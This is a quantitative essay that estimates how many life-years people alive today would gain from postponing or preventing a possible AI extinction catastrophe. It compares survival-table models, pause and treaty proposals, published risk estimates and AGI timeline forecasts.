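Another simplification lets people die at different times but gives everyone the same risk of dying in any year, whatever their age. Bostrom uses this model to study how long to wait before launching superintelligence. He sets the average remaining life at 40 years, which means a death rate, h, of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. The number of today's people still alive then falls exponentially:

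N(t) = 8.3 × e^(−t/40)

The gain from a postponement is then:

G(T,d) = 8.3 × 40 × e^(−T/40) × (1 − e^(−d/40))

For a decade starting now, the model gives a gain of 332 × (1 − 0.779), or about 73 billion life-years. Each further ten years until the default date lowers the gain by 22 percent, so decades starting in 10, 30, 50 and 70 years give about 57, 35, 21 and 13 billion. Compared with the survival table, the model's figure is 8 percent too low for a decade starting now, about a third too low for one starting in 30 years, and about 30 percent too high for one starting in 70 years.

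The gains come out too low at first because the model's constant death rate is too high. At that rate, about 205 million of the people alive today would die in the first year, or 560,000 a day, more than three times the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites in the same paper. The world's population is young, and in the survival table today's people die at an average rate of about 0.9 percent a year over the next decade. By 2056, 3.9 billion of them are still alive under the constant death rate, compared with 5.8 billion in the table.

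As the group ages, its real death rate rises, passing 2.5 percent a year in about 40 years and averaging about 9 percent a year in the decade after 2096. The constant death rate model and the survival table give similar numbers of people alive in 2096, 1.44 billion and 1.41 billion. But the model ignores their aging, so on average they live 8.8 years of the added decade instead of 6.9. By 2126, any survivors of the group will be at least 100. The model still has 680 million of them alive, with another 40 years to live on average, while the survival table has fewer than 10 million.

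Raising the average to 44.8 years increases the gain for a default date 30 years away from 35 to 38 billion life-years, compared with 53 billion in the table. For a date 70 years away, the gain rises from 13 to 16 billion, which is further from the table's figure. The model goes wrong because it uses a single death rate for people of all ages. Bostrom acknowledges that older people are more likely to die soon, and gives this as a reason why old and young people would prefer different launch dates, but the model doesn't account for it.

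Assuming a constant death rate happens to give the right total for the life-years still at stake in 30 years, 157 billion, because two errors cancel. It leaves a third fewer of the people alive today still living in 2056 than the survival table does, but gives each of them an average of 40 more years instead of 27. The errors no longer cancel at later dates. In 50 years, the constant rate gives 95 billion life-years at stake, compared with 62 billion in the table.

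For a catastrophe expected within a few years, any of the three methods gives a usable estimate of what a ten-year postponement is worth. For later dates, only the survival table gets both the postponement and full prevention about right. All figures are in billions of life-years:

| Default date, T | Ten-year postponement: survival table | Ten-year postponement: everyone lives 40 more years | Ten-year postponement: constant death rate | Full prevention: survival table | Full prevention: everyone lives 40 more years | Full prevention: constant death rate |
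|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80 | 83 | 73 | 372 | 332 | 332 |
| In 10 years | 72 | 83 | 57 | 292 | 249 | 259 |
| In 30 years | 53 | 83 | 35 | 157 | 83 | 157 |
| In 50 years | 30 | 0 | 21 | 62 | 0 | 95 |
| In 70 years | 9.7 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 58 |

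## Decades of postponement compared with prevention

Some proposals would hold back superintelligence for decades rather than weeks. Even if such a halt eventually failed, people alive today would still have gained most of the life-years that permanent prevention would give them, because most of them would already have died of other causes.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, but they don't seem to want a permanent ban. Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition.

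In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban large training runs and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The agreement would have "unlimited duration", with a review every three years, and they expect the halt to last "potentially decades". Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the purpose as "breathing room" for research and international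 coordination.

The halt could also end before anyone meets those conditions. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, although it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can fail, as when North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Secret projects and countries outside the agreement also threaten the halt.

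Narrower agreements would probably gain much less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A ban only on large training runs would weaken over time, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could match one that needs about 240 times as much computing power today. The draft therefore also restricts research.

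*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. 80,000 Hours discusses the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If a catastrophe would otherwise have followed immediately after full automation, and the plan only postponed it to the start of 2040, people alive today would gain about 86 billion life-years, or 24 percent of what prevention would save.

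### How much of prevention a delay secures

Suppose the catastrophe would otherwise come in 2036, ten years from now. In the survival table, 7.62 billion of today's people are still alive then, with 292 billion life-years ahead of them. Postponing the catastrophe by d years secures this share of those years:

G(T,d) / R(T) = 1 − R(T + d) / R(T)

Postponing the catastrophe by 30 years moves it to 2066, when people alive today would have 104 billion life-years left. Prevention would save 292 billion life-years, so the postponement saves 1 − 104/292, or 64 percent, as many.

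| Postponement from 2036 | New date | Life-years gained, in billions | Share of prevention | People alive today whom the catastrophe still kills, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2046 | 72 | 25% | 6.78 |
| 20 years | 2056 | 135 | 46% | 5.81 |
| 30 years | 2066 | 188 | 64% | 4.74 |
| 50 years | 2086 | 260 | 89% | 2.46 |
| 70 years | 2106 | 289 | 99% | 0.57 |
| Prevention | – | 292 | 100% | 0 |

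Prevention lets people live until they die of something else, and a long enough postponement does the same. Only 570 million of the people alive today would still be alive in 2106, and at current death rates they would live another six years on average. Preventing the catastrophe, instead of postponing it to 2106, would therefore save them only 3.3 billion life-years.

Delaying the catastrophe by about 22 years gives people alive today half the life-years they would gain from preventing it, and a delay of about 51 years gives them 90 percent. A treaty that collapses after 50 years is therefore nearly as good for them as one that never collapses. A six-month delay, as in the case where the United States pauses alone, gives them just over 1 percent, and a two-year delay gives them 5 percent.

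These shares are the same whatever the probability of the catastrophe, provided the delay doesn't change it. If death rates fall by 0.9 percent a year, however, people have more years left late in the century, and a 50-year delay secures roughly 85 percent instead of 89 percent. The comparison also leaves out any life-extending medicine that a long halt would delay.

### How many years of delay equal prevention

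Setting the gain from a short postponement, N(T) × d, equal to the gain from prevention, R(T), gives an exchange rate between the two:

d = R(T) / N(T)

This is the average number of years that people alive at T have left. If none of them died during that many years, they would together live as many life-years as prevention saves. For a catastrophe in ten years, the figure is 292/7.62, or about 38 years. It falls to 27 years for a catastrophe in 30 years and 17 years for one in 50, because today's people will be older by then and have fewer years left.

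A real delay of 38 years gains less than prevention because people die during it. If the delay starts in 2036, it gains about 76 percent as much as prevention does.

The exchange rate is more useful for converting short delays into equivalent reductions in risk. For a catastrophe in ten years, each year of delay is worth about as much as cutting the probability p by 1/38 (2.6 percent) of its current level, for example from 10 percent to about 9.74 percent. For a catastrophe in 50 years, a year of delay is worth a cut of nearly 6 percent of the current level.

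Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause may be too short. A pause that moved the catastrophe from 2036 to 2041 would gain people alive today 37 billion life-years, or 13 percent of the gain from prevention, even if nobody made any progress on safety. If the pause also halved the probability of catastrophe, it would achieve 56 percent of the gain from prevention. Most of that would come from the lower risk, so for a pause of this length the safety work matters more than the extra time.

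### Eight billion lives saved

The essay *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* considers whether preventing extinction is like "saving 8 billion lives", one for each person alive today. Describing a postponement that way can greatly overstate its benefit.

Delaying a catastrophe from 2036 to 2037 keeps 7.6 billion of the people alive today from dying in 2036, but each gains at most one year. Prevention would give them an average of 38 years each, so counting them all as lives saved overstates the gain from the delay by a factor of about 38. In life-years, a one-year delay is equivalent to saving about 200 million of them outright, and a ten-year delay to saving 1.9 billion. Counting everyone as saved overstates the value of a ten-year delay by a factor of four, but the value of a 50-year delay by only 12 percent.

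The number of life-years gained per life saved also depends on when the catastrophe would have happened. Preventing one in 2036 saves 7.6 billion of the people alive today, who would then have an average of 38 years left, while preventing one in 2076 saves 3.6 billion, who would have an average of 17. Saving a child who lives another 55 years adds about as many life-years as saving three of those people in 2076.

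Counting only the people who escape the catastrophe, by contrast, understates the benefit of postponing it. If the catastrophe moves from 2036 to 2046, 840 million people alive today die of other causes in between. They are 11 percent of the people it would have killed in 2036, but the delay gains 25 percent of the life-years that prevention would, because the other 6.78 billion live ten more years before the catastrophe kills them.

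### The replacement puzzle

A reader of the one-day estimate pointed out that a 100-year delay can appear to gain nothing. Suppose the world always has 10 billion people, with an average of 50 years left. Extinction today would destroy 500 billion years of potential life. In 100 years, nearly everyone alive now will have died, but 10 billion other people will have taken their place, also with an average of 50 years left, so extinction would still destroy 500 billion years. If the population had grown in the meantime, the delay would appear to make things worse.

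The calculation leaves out the century in between. During those 100 years, a constant population of 10 billion lives 1,000 billion life-years that would be lost if extinction came today. People alive at the start live about half of these, the 500 billion years they had left, and people born later live the rest.

The two losses of 500 billion life-years also fall on different people. Extinction today takes the years from people alive now, while extinction in a century takes them from people who would never have been born if it had come today. Those later victims lose 500 billion years compared with a world where extinction never happens, but they don't lose anything compared with a world where it happened a century earlier.

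More realistic numbers give a similar result. Suppose that 134 million children are born each year, the figure implied by the UN's estimates for 2024, and that death rates stay as they are. The world's population then levels off at about 9.9 billion, a little below the UN's projected peak. A catastrophe in 2036 would take 385 billion life-years from the people alive at the time, and one in 2106 would take about 396 billion. The 70-year delay increases the loss from the catastrophe by 11 billion life-years, but people would live about 681 billion life-years during the delay.

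N(t) avoids the puzzle because it covers a fixed group of people, who would lose 292 billion life-years if extinction came in 2036 but only 3.3 billion if it came in 2106.

### Whose years count

Some person-affecting views count people born after today. Lewis distinguishes views that count only people who exist now from views that also count people who will exist regardless of what we do. Lewis gives the example of a bomb with a 1,000-year timer. None of its victims is alive today, but they would exist whether or not someone planted the bomb, so on the second kind of view it still harms them.

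When the choice is between a catastrophe in 2036 and a later one, children born before 2036 exist either way. Children born after 2036 exist only if the catastrophe is delayed. With 134 million births a year, a rough calculation gives the following gains, in billions of life-years:

| Postponement from 2036 | People alive today | Children born before 2036 | Children born during the delay | Everyone |
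|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 72 | 13 | 7 | 92 |
| 20 years | 135 | 26 | 26 | 187 |
| 30 years | 188 | 38 | 58 | 284 |
| 50 years | 260 | 62 | 160 | 482 |
| 70 years | 289 | 83 | 309 | 681 |
| Prevention | 292 | 93 | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |

Counting children born before 2036 raises the value of a ten-year delay from 72 to 85 billion life-years. It raises the value of prevention by more, from 292 to 385 billion, because these children have most of their lives ahead of them. A ten-year delay therefore provides 22 percent of the value of prevention instead of 25 percent, and a 50-year delay provides 84 percent instead of 89 percent.

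Children born during a ten-year delay add little to the total, since they are under ten when it ends. In a 70-year delay, they account for almost half of the years lived. If those years count as much as anyone else's, no finite delay comes close to permanent prevention, because new generations would keep being born. The essay on extra lives mentions estimates of 80 billion people over the next ten generations and 625 quadrillion who could ever be born.

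Under the "exist anyway" view, the value of prevention also depends on which options are compared. If the options include a catastrophe in 2036, only people born before then exist in every case. Prevention gives them 13 billion more life-years than a 70-year delay, so the delay is almost as good for them. If the only choice is between a catastrophe in 2106 and none, everyone alive in 2106 exists either way, and prevention gives them 396 billion more life-years. Most of these people, like the bomb's victims, aren't alive today.

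The view is also hard to apply to particular children. A worldwide halt would change people's jobs, where they live and when they have children, so many of the children born in 2035 would be different people from those born without a halt. For simplicity, the table treats them as the same people.

### Whether a later extinction is worse

Some people think delay can make extinction worse because more people would be alive to have their lives cut short. *Guys I might be an e/acc*, an online post that considers whether to support an AI pause, reaches this position. "E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress.

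The post counts deaths, assuming that AGI is 40 years away, that 60 million people die each year until then, and that AGI has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected total is 2.4 billion ordinary deaths plus 0.8 billion from AI, or 3.2 billion. A ten-year pause halves the risk but adds 600 million ordinary deaths, which brings the total to 3.4 billion. The author therefore leaned very weakly against a pause.

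A commenter asked whether a pause that only delayed certain extinction by ten years would count as 600 million extra deaths and nothing positive, even though it would add 80 billion years of life. The author was "happy to bite this bullet" and would prefer the universe to end in 100 years rather than 200, if the population kept growing until the end.

The 600 million extra deaths can't all be deaths of people alive today, because each of those people dies once, with or without the pause. The post keeps the population at 8 billion while 60 million people die each year, so births must replace those who die. If extinction is certain, the extra deaths come from extra births. The example with 100 and 200 years leaves out today's people, since hardly any of them would be alive at either date.

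Another commenter suggested using quality-adjusted life-years, which give less weight to years lived in poor health. The result reverses even with unadjusted life-years if we count only people alive today and drop the post's assumption that safe AI would end death. People alive today lose an expected 10.4 billion life-years without the pause (10 percent of 104 billion) and 3.1 billion with it (5 percent of 62 billion). The pause therefore saves them 7.3 billion life-years, of which 5.2 billion come from the lower risk and 2.1 billion from postponing the remaining risk.

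The author later clarified that a later extinction would be worse if the population had grown by a billion or two. If the population were the same size, the date would hardly matter, apart from a mild preference for humanity to continue. This resembles the replacement puzzle, but it is a moral view rather than an arithmetic mistake. Someone can accept that people live hundreds of billions of extra years during a delay and still think it wrong to bring more people into the world only for them to die in a catastrophe.

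For a ten-year delay from 2036, that objection concerns about 1.3 billion children who would be born during the delay and killed at the end of it, at an average age of about five. But the delay would give people who would exist anyway 85 billion more life-years, or about 65 for every child born and killed. Someone who prefers the earlier catastrophe for the children's sake would have to think that preventing one such short life is worth giving up about 65 years of other people's lives.

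## When the date of the catastrophe is unknown

Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe would happen, if one happens at all. We can therefore spread its probability p over many possible dates, work out the gain for each date, and average the results.

### The price of one year's risk

In 2018, Lewis estimated the cost of saving a life-year by reducing the risk of extinction from any cause. Lewis put that risk at 1 percent over the century and spread it evenly, which makes it 0.01 percent in each year. A hypothetical project costing $1 billion a year would cut the risk by a hundredth, from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. Of the 247 billion life-years that the 7.6 billion people then alive had left by Lewis's count, each year of the project would save about 330,000. (The rounded inputs give only 247,000. Lewis used a risk reduction of about 1.3 in a million per year instead of 1 in a million.)

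Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000 per life-year, but Lewis reports a mean of $9,200 and a range of $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is higher because the inputs are uncertain and the model averages the resulting costs per life-year. Bad outcomes raise this average more than good ones lower it. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 or 560,000 life-years, for an average of 330,000. The cost per life-year is then either $10,000 or about $1,800, which averages about $5,900.

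Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk costs more per life-year than the best global health programmes but less than extra healthcare spending in rich countries. The price used earlier for GiveWell's unfunded projects, $0.50 per day of life, is about $180 per life-year, a fiftieth of Lewis's mean cost for reducing extinction risk.

The $9,200 covers only one year's risk. In Lewis's example, $1 billion spent in 2018 lowers the chance of extinction during 2018 from 0.0001 to 0.000099 and doesn't change the risk in later years. Spending the same money on the risk in 2028 would do less for people who were alive in 2018, because some would have died and the rest would be ten years older. The survival table shows a similar drop for people alive today, from 372 billion life-years left now to 292 billion in ten years. The same cut in risk would then save 22 percent fewer life-years, and a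 price of $9,200 would rise to about $11,700.

Lewis also thought the risk was probably lower in 2018 than it would be later in the century. If so, 2018 accounted for less than a hundredth of the century's risk, and $1 billion spent that year bought even less.

### Counting a century of risk

A commenter on Lewis's post made a much more favourable estimate for AI safety research. The commenter assumed a 10% risk of AI killing everyone within 50 years, and that an extra $1 billion of research could lower that risk to 9.9%. With 8 billion people, that saves an expected 8 million lives at $125 each.

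The commenter estimates that $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, compared with roughly one in a million in Lewis's estimate. The commenter's higher risk accounts for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 100 arises because the commenter's $1 billion lowers the risk for the whole period, while Lewis's project has to spend $1 billion every year.

The figure of $125 per life is too low because it is based on saving all 8 billion people alive today, and some of them would die of other causes before the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is equally likely to come at any time in the next 50 years, an average of 6.2 billion of them would still be alive when it came, which raises the cost to about $160 per life. They would also be older and have fewer years left to lose. Averaged over the 50 years, they would lose 197 billion life-years, or 53 percent of the 372 billion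 that people would lose if the catastrophe came now.

The overcount is larger over a century. If the catastrophe is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 100 years, people alive today would lose about 106 billion life-years on average, or 29 percent of the 372 billion they have left. Multiplying a century's risk by all 372 billion therefore overstates the expected loss by a factor of 3.5. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from the first 50 years, because a catastrophe in the second 50 would take only 15 billion life-years on average.

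Another commenter allowed for population change but included people not yet born, multiplying the 9.8 billion people projected for 2050 by 25 healthy years each to get 245 billion healthy life-years. About 6.4 billion of the people alive today will still be living in 2050, with an average of 30 years left, so they would lose about 194 billion life-years in a catastrophe that year.

### Moving every date back

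A short postponement of a catastrophe with a known date gains about N(T) × d. If the date is uncertain, the same calculation works with an average. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2036 or 2076. There would be 7.62 billion of today's people alive at the first date and 3.60 billion at the second, an average of 5.61 billion. If p is 10 percent, moving both dates back by a year gains an expected 0.56 billion life-years. For any number of dates:

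expected gain ≈ p × d × average of N(T)

The average gives each date a weight equal to its share of the probability. For dates spread evenly over the next L years, it is easy to read from the survival table, because the area under N(t) up to year L is R(0) − R(L):

average of N(T) = [R(0) − R(L)] / L

For an even 50-year spread, this is (372 − 62) / 50, or 6.2 billion. The formula reflects the effect of a one-year delay, which moves the first year's risk to just after the last year. If p is 10 percent, that risk is a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would have taken 372 billion life-years and now takes 62 billion. The gain is 0.2 percent of the 310 billion difference, or 0.62 billion.

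The table compares three spreads, all with p at 10 percent:

| When the catastrophe would come | Average number of today's people still alive, in billions | Gain from a one-year postponement, in billions of life-years | Average years at stake, in billions | Gain from full prevention, in billions of life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.30 | 0.83 | 372 | 37 |
| Any time in the next 50 years | 6.20 | 0.62 | 197 | 20 |
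| Any time in the next 100 years | 3.72 | 0.37 | 106 | 11 |

The middle date is usually good enough for valuing a short postponement. The number of today's people still alive, N(t), falls in nearly a straight line for most of the century, so early and late dates balance out. The middle of the 100-year spread is 2076, when 3.60 billion of today's people will be alive, close to the average of 3.72 billion. The middle date gives a bad answer for full prevention. Preventing a catastrophe in 2076 would save 62 billion life-years, but the average over the century is 106 billion, because an early date raises the loss above the 2076 figure by far more than a late date lowers it.

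### Suspending the risk for a year

Some measures remove the risk for a while without changing the risk afterwards. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent every year, which adds up to about 63 percent over a century. A measure of this kind cuts the risk to zero for one year, and then it returns to 1 percent.

The suspension spares people a 1 percent chance of losing all their remaining years. They would not live all 372 billion of those years, however, because they would still face the risk every year after that. The chance of reaching year t without a catastrophe is e^(−0.01t), so the life-years they can expect are:

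∫ N(t) · e^(−0.01t) dt ≈ 284 billion

One percent of 284 billion is about 2.8 billion life-years, which is the gain from the suspension.

Suspending a steady risk for a year is the same as moving every possible date of the catastrophe back by a year. Without the suspension, the chance that the catastrophe comes in the first year is 1 percent, in the second 0.99 percent, in the third 0.98 percent, and so on. With the suspension, the chance is zero in the first year, 1 percent in the second, 0.99 percent in the third, and so on.

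The general rule gives the same result. A steady risk that never ends makes the catastrophe certain eventually, so p is 100 percent. But there is a 41 percent chance that it comes more than 90 years from now, when almost nobody alive today will still be living. The average of N(T) is therefore only 2.8 billion people, and each gains about a year.

If the yearly risk changes over time, suspending it and shifting it have different effects. Switching off dangerous systems for a year would suspend the risk, while a pause in building them would be closer to shifting it. Suppose no AI will be able to kill everyone before 2036, and p is 10 percent in that year. Suspending this year's risk gains nothing, because there is none. Delaying AI development so that the danger arrives in 2037 gains 0.76 billion life-years. If the risk is spread evenly over 50 years, suspension gains slightly more than a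 shift, about 0.70 billion life-years compared with 0.62 billion, because it removes the first year's risk instead of moving it to the end.

### Published values of p

Estimates of p differ widely, partly because respondents were asked different questions. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The paper also reports a mean of 50.5 percent from a Harvard audience asked a similar question before a talk on the subject, but those people had chosen to attend. The figure in the title of *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) comes from asking 241 AI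 models the researchers' question.

The expected gain is proportional to p, so anyone who trusts all the researchers equally should use the mean of their estimates, which is more than three times the median. But the survey's figure also covers permanent disempowerment, and people could be disempowered and still live out their lives. A value of p for counting lost life-years should include only outcomes in which everyone dies, so it should be lower than the survey's figure.

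Individual estimates also cover different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent. Amodei's 25 percent is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include disasters that most people survive.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. If that risk is spread evenly over the decade, a year's postponement gains at least 0.80 billion life-years, more than twice the gain when a 10 percent risk is spread over a century. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some higher estimates. In an interview it cites, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but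 gave no time limit. At that risk, a year's delay would gain 4.2 billion life-years if the catastrophe were due now, or 1.9 billion if the risk were spread over a century.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. On that estimate, postponing the catastrophe by a year would gain about 5.7 billion life-years. The gain from a slowdown is measured from the date the catastrophe would happen without one, so an estimate that assumes no slowdown is more useful for valuing it. An estimate that already allows for a likely slowdown would understate the gain.

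### A worked example with a 2026 forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on when AGI will arrive. The survey defined AGI as an AI system on sale to the public that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all useful non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

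An AI extinction catastrophe could come years after AGI arrives, or never. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates six events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, including the creation of a system with a given ability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death. Only everyone's death ends the count of life-years. A dangerous system could appear inside a laboratory before anyone sells one.

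Suppose that the catastrophe has a total probability of 10 percent and would come as soon as AGI arrives. The forecast gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving in each of the periods 2026 to 2039, 2039 to 2050, 2050 to 2065, and 2065 to 2100. If each 25 percent is spread evenly over its period, the average numbers of today's people still alive in the four periods are 7.9, 6.9, 5.7 and 2.9 billion. These numbers average 5.8 billion, so postponing every date by one year gains 0.1 × 1 year × 5.8 billion people, or 0.58 billion life-years. Using only the median date gives 0.64 billion, which is 10 percent too high because the median does not reflect the long tail of late dates.

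This calculation leaves out the 80 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2100 because the 10 percent is the total probability of catastrophe, which already accounts for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive. If 10 percent were the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2100, p would be 8 percent and the gain would be 0.47 billion life-years.

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Doubling or halving the median date means doubling or halving the time from 2026 to every possible date of the catastrophe.

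| Assumption | Gain from a one-year postponement, in billions of life-years | Gain from full prevention, in billions of life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Median 2050, p = 10% | 0.58 | 19 |
| p doubled to 20% | 1.17 | 37 |
| Median twice as far away (2074) | 0.37 | 11 |
| Median half as far away (2038) | 0.72 | 27 |
| Catastrophe five years after AGI | 0.54 | 16 |

Doubling p doubles both gains, while doubling the time until the median date cuts the gain from a one-year postponement by only 37 percent and the gain from prevention by only 43 percent. The gain from a one-year postponement would halve if the median moved from 2050 to about 2087. Halving the time until the median date adds only about a quarter, because most people alive today will still be alive in 2050.

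There is good reason to suspect that the experts' median is too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that both superforecasters and AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

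Forecasts have also moved quickly this year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, one forecaster in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a 60 percent chance of reaching that milestone by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, which leaves a 20 percent chance of a longer wait. By November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

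Using the shortest of these forecasts changes the result less than using a different estimate of p can. If the catastrophe were due at the end of 2028, with p still at 10 percent, a year's postponement would gain 0.82 billion life-years, 40 percent more than with the experts' dates. Replacing the surveyed researchers' median p of 5 percent with their mean of 16.2 percent more than triples the gain.

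The date of the catastrophe matters more than p only if the catastrophe might be a lifetime away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how much a question's wording can change the forecast date. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, but a median more than 69 years later for the "full automation of labor". If a catastrophe with p at 10 percent came in 2047, postponing it by a year would gain people alive today about 0.67 billion life-years. If it came in 2116, when only about 110 million of them would still be alive, the gain would be about 0.01 billion.

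## Who gains the years: a child, a 40-year-old and a 70-year-old

Postponing the catastrophe from 2056 to 2066 gives people alive today an average of 6.4 more years of life. At current world death rates, someone who is 10 today gains 9.5 years, a 40-year-old gains 6.6 years, and a 70-year-old gains about 16 days.

To work out the 40-year-old's gain, start with 1,000 newborns in GeoRank's world life table. Of these, 921 reach age 40. The added decade falls between the ages of 70 and 80, when the number still alive drops from 710 to 490. Adding up the survivors year by year, the group lives 6,092 years in that decade. Sharing those years among the 921 people who were alive at 40 gives each of them an average gain of:

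6,092 / 921 = 6.6 years

The table repeats the calculation for all three people and both dates. It also uses GeoRank's figures for Japan, where life expectancy at birth is 85.1 years, and Mali, where it is 61.1. All gains are in years.

| Age now | 2036 to 2046: world | Japan | Mali | 2056 to 2066: world | Japan | Mali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| 40 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
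| 70 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |

Where someone lives makes little difference to a child's gain but a large difference to an old person's. If the catastrophe moves from 2036 to 2046, a 70-year-old in Japan gains more than three times as much as one in Mali. At world death rates, a 70-year-old woman gains 5.3 years from the same postponement, and a 70-year-old man gains 4.1.

Postponing the catastrophe from 2036 to 2046 gives the 70-year-old 81 percent of the years that preventing it would. The 40-year-old gets 32 percent and the child only 17 percent, because the child would still have had 57 years to live.

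Postponing the catastrophe by a decade gains less than one year for people who are now over about 83 if it is due in ten years, and for people over about 60 if it is due in 30. At world death rates, a 58-year-old gains 7.7 years if the catastrophe moves from 2036 to 2046, but only 1.4 years if it moves from 2056 to 2066.

### Two personal estimates from 2022 and 2023

In 2022, a 23-year-old man in the UK estimated his chance of dying from AI over the next 30 years. He combined UK death rates, a forecast of when AGI would arrive, and a 7.9 percent risk of catastrophe if it did. He put his chance of dying from AI at 3.7 percent and from natural causes at 5.3 percent, so AI accounted for 41 percent of his estimated risk of dying by 2052.

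That share is high mainly because few people die between the ages of 23 and 53. With world death rates and the same 3.7 percent risk from AI, AI would account for about 48 percent of a ten-year-old's risk of dying within 30 years, 14 percent of a 40-year-old's, and less than 4 percent of a 70-year-old's.

The 7.9 percent also covered disasters that leave people alive but powerless, so it overstated the chance of death. One critic pointed out that if the AI risk were off by a factor of ten in either direction, AI's share of the total could be anywhere from about 6 to 87 percent. The writer thought his inputs were too low. His rough guess was a 25 percent risk once AGI arrived, with a median arrival date of 2040.

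In 2023, another writer simulated the future of someone born in the United States in 2001. The simulation used US death rates, a forecast with a median AGI date of 2034, and the writer's own estimates of the danger, which were pessimistic for early AGI dates and lower for later ones. It assumed that if people survived AGI, they had an 80 percent chance of eventually curing ageing, after an average of five years.

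| Outcome for someone born in 2001 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever cures ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before the cure | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing cured | 43% |

The chance of dying from AI is more than nine times as high in the later model as in the 2022 estimate. The risk once AGI arrives is about five times as high: 39 percent of those who live to see AGI die from it (35 out of 90), compared with 7.9 percent in the earlier model. The chance of living to see AGI is also about twice as high, at 90 percent over a lifetime compared with about 47 percent by 2052.

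The 2023 writer also tried milder assumptions, with a median AGI date of 2056 and a risk that started at 15 percent in 2023 and fell to 1 percent by 2060. Under these assumptions, the chance of dying from AGI dropped to between 1 and 4 percent for most people. A commenter doubted the model's assumption of a quick cure for ageing, because experiments on ageing have to wait for people to age.

Neither model calculated the gain from a postponement, but their dates imply very different ages above which people would gain little from one. The 2022 model put the chance of AGI by 2052 at roughly 50%. If a catastrophe came that year, a ten-year postponement would add less than one year of life, on average, for people who were over about 60 in 2022. With the 2023 model's median date of 2034, that age rises to about 81, and with its milder date of 2056, it falls to about 57.

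Some forecasts have since moved much earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts' median forecast is still 2050, but Lifland and colleagues think AI able to do all white-collar work could arrive before 2028. If a catastrophe were due at the end of 2028, a ten-year postponement would give a 70-year-old 7.9 more years and a 90-year-old 2.7, and the cut-off would be close to 100.

### Poor countries and rich ones

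People in poor countries die younger on average, but they are also younger now. Bostrom writes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He writes that this gap narrows considerably when measured in average remaining years but "does not close, let alone reverse."

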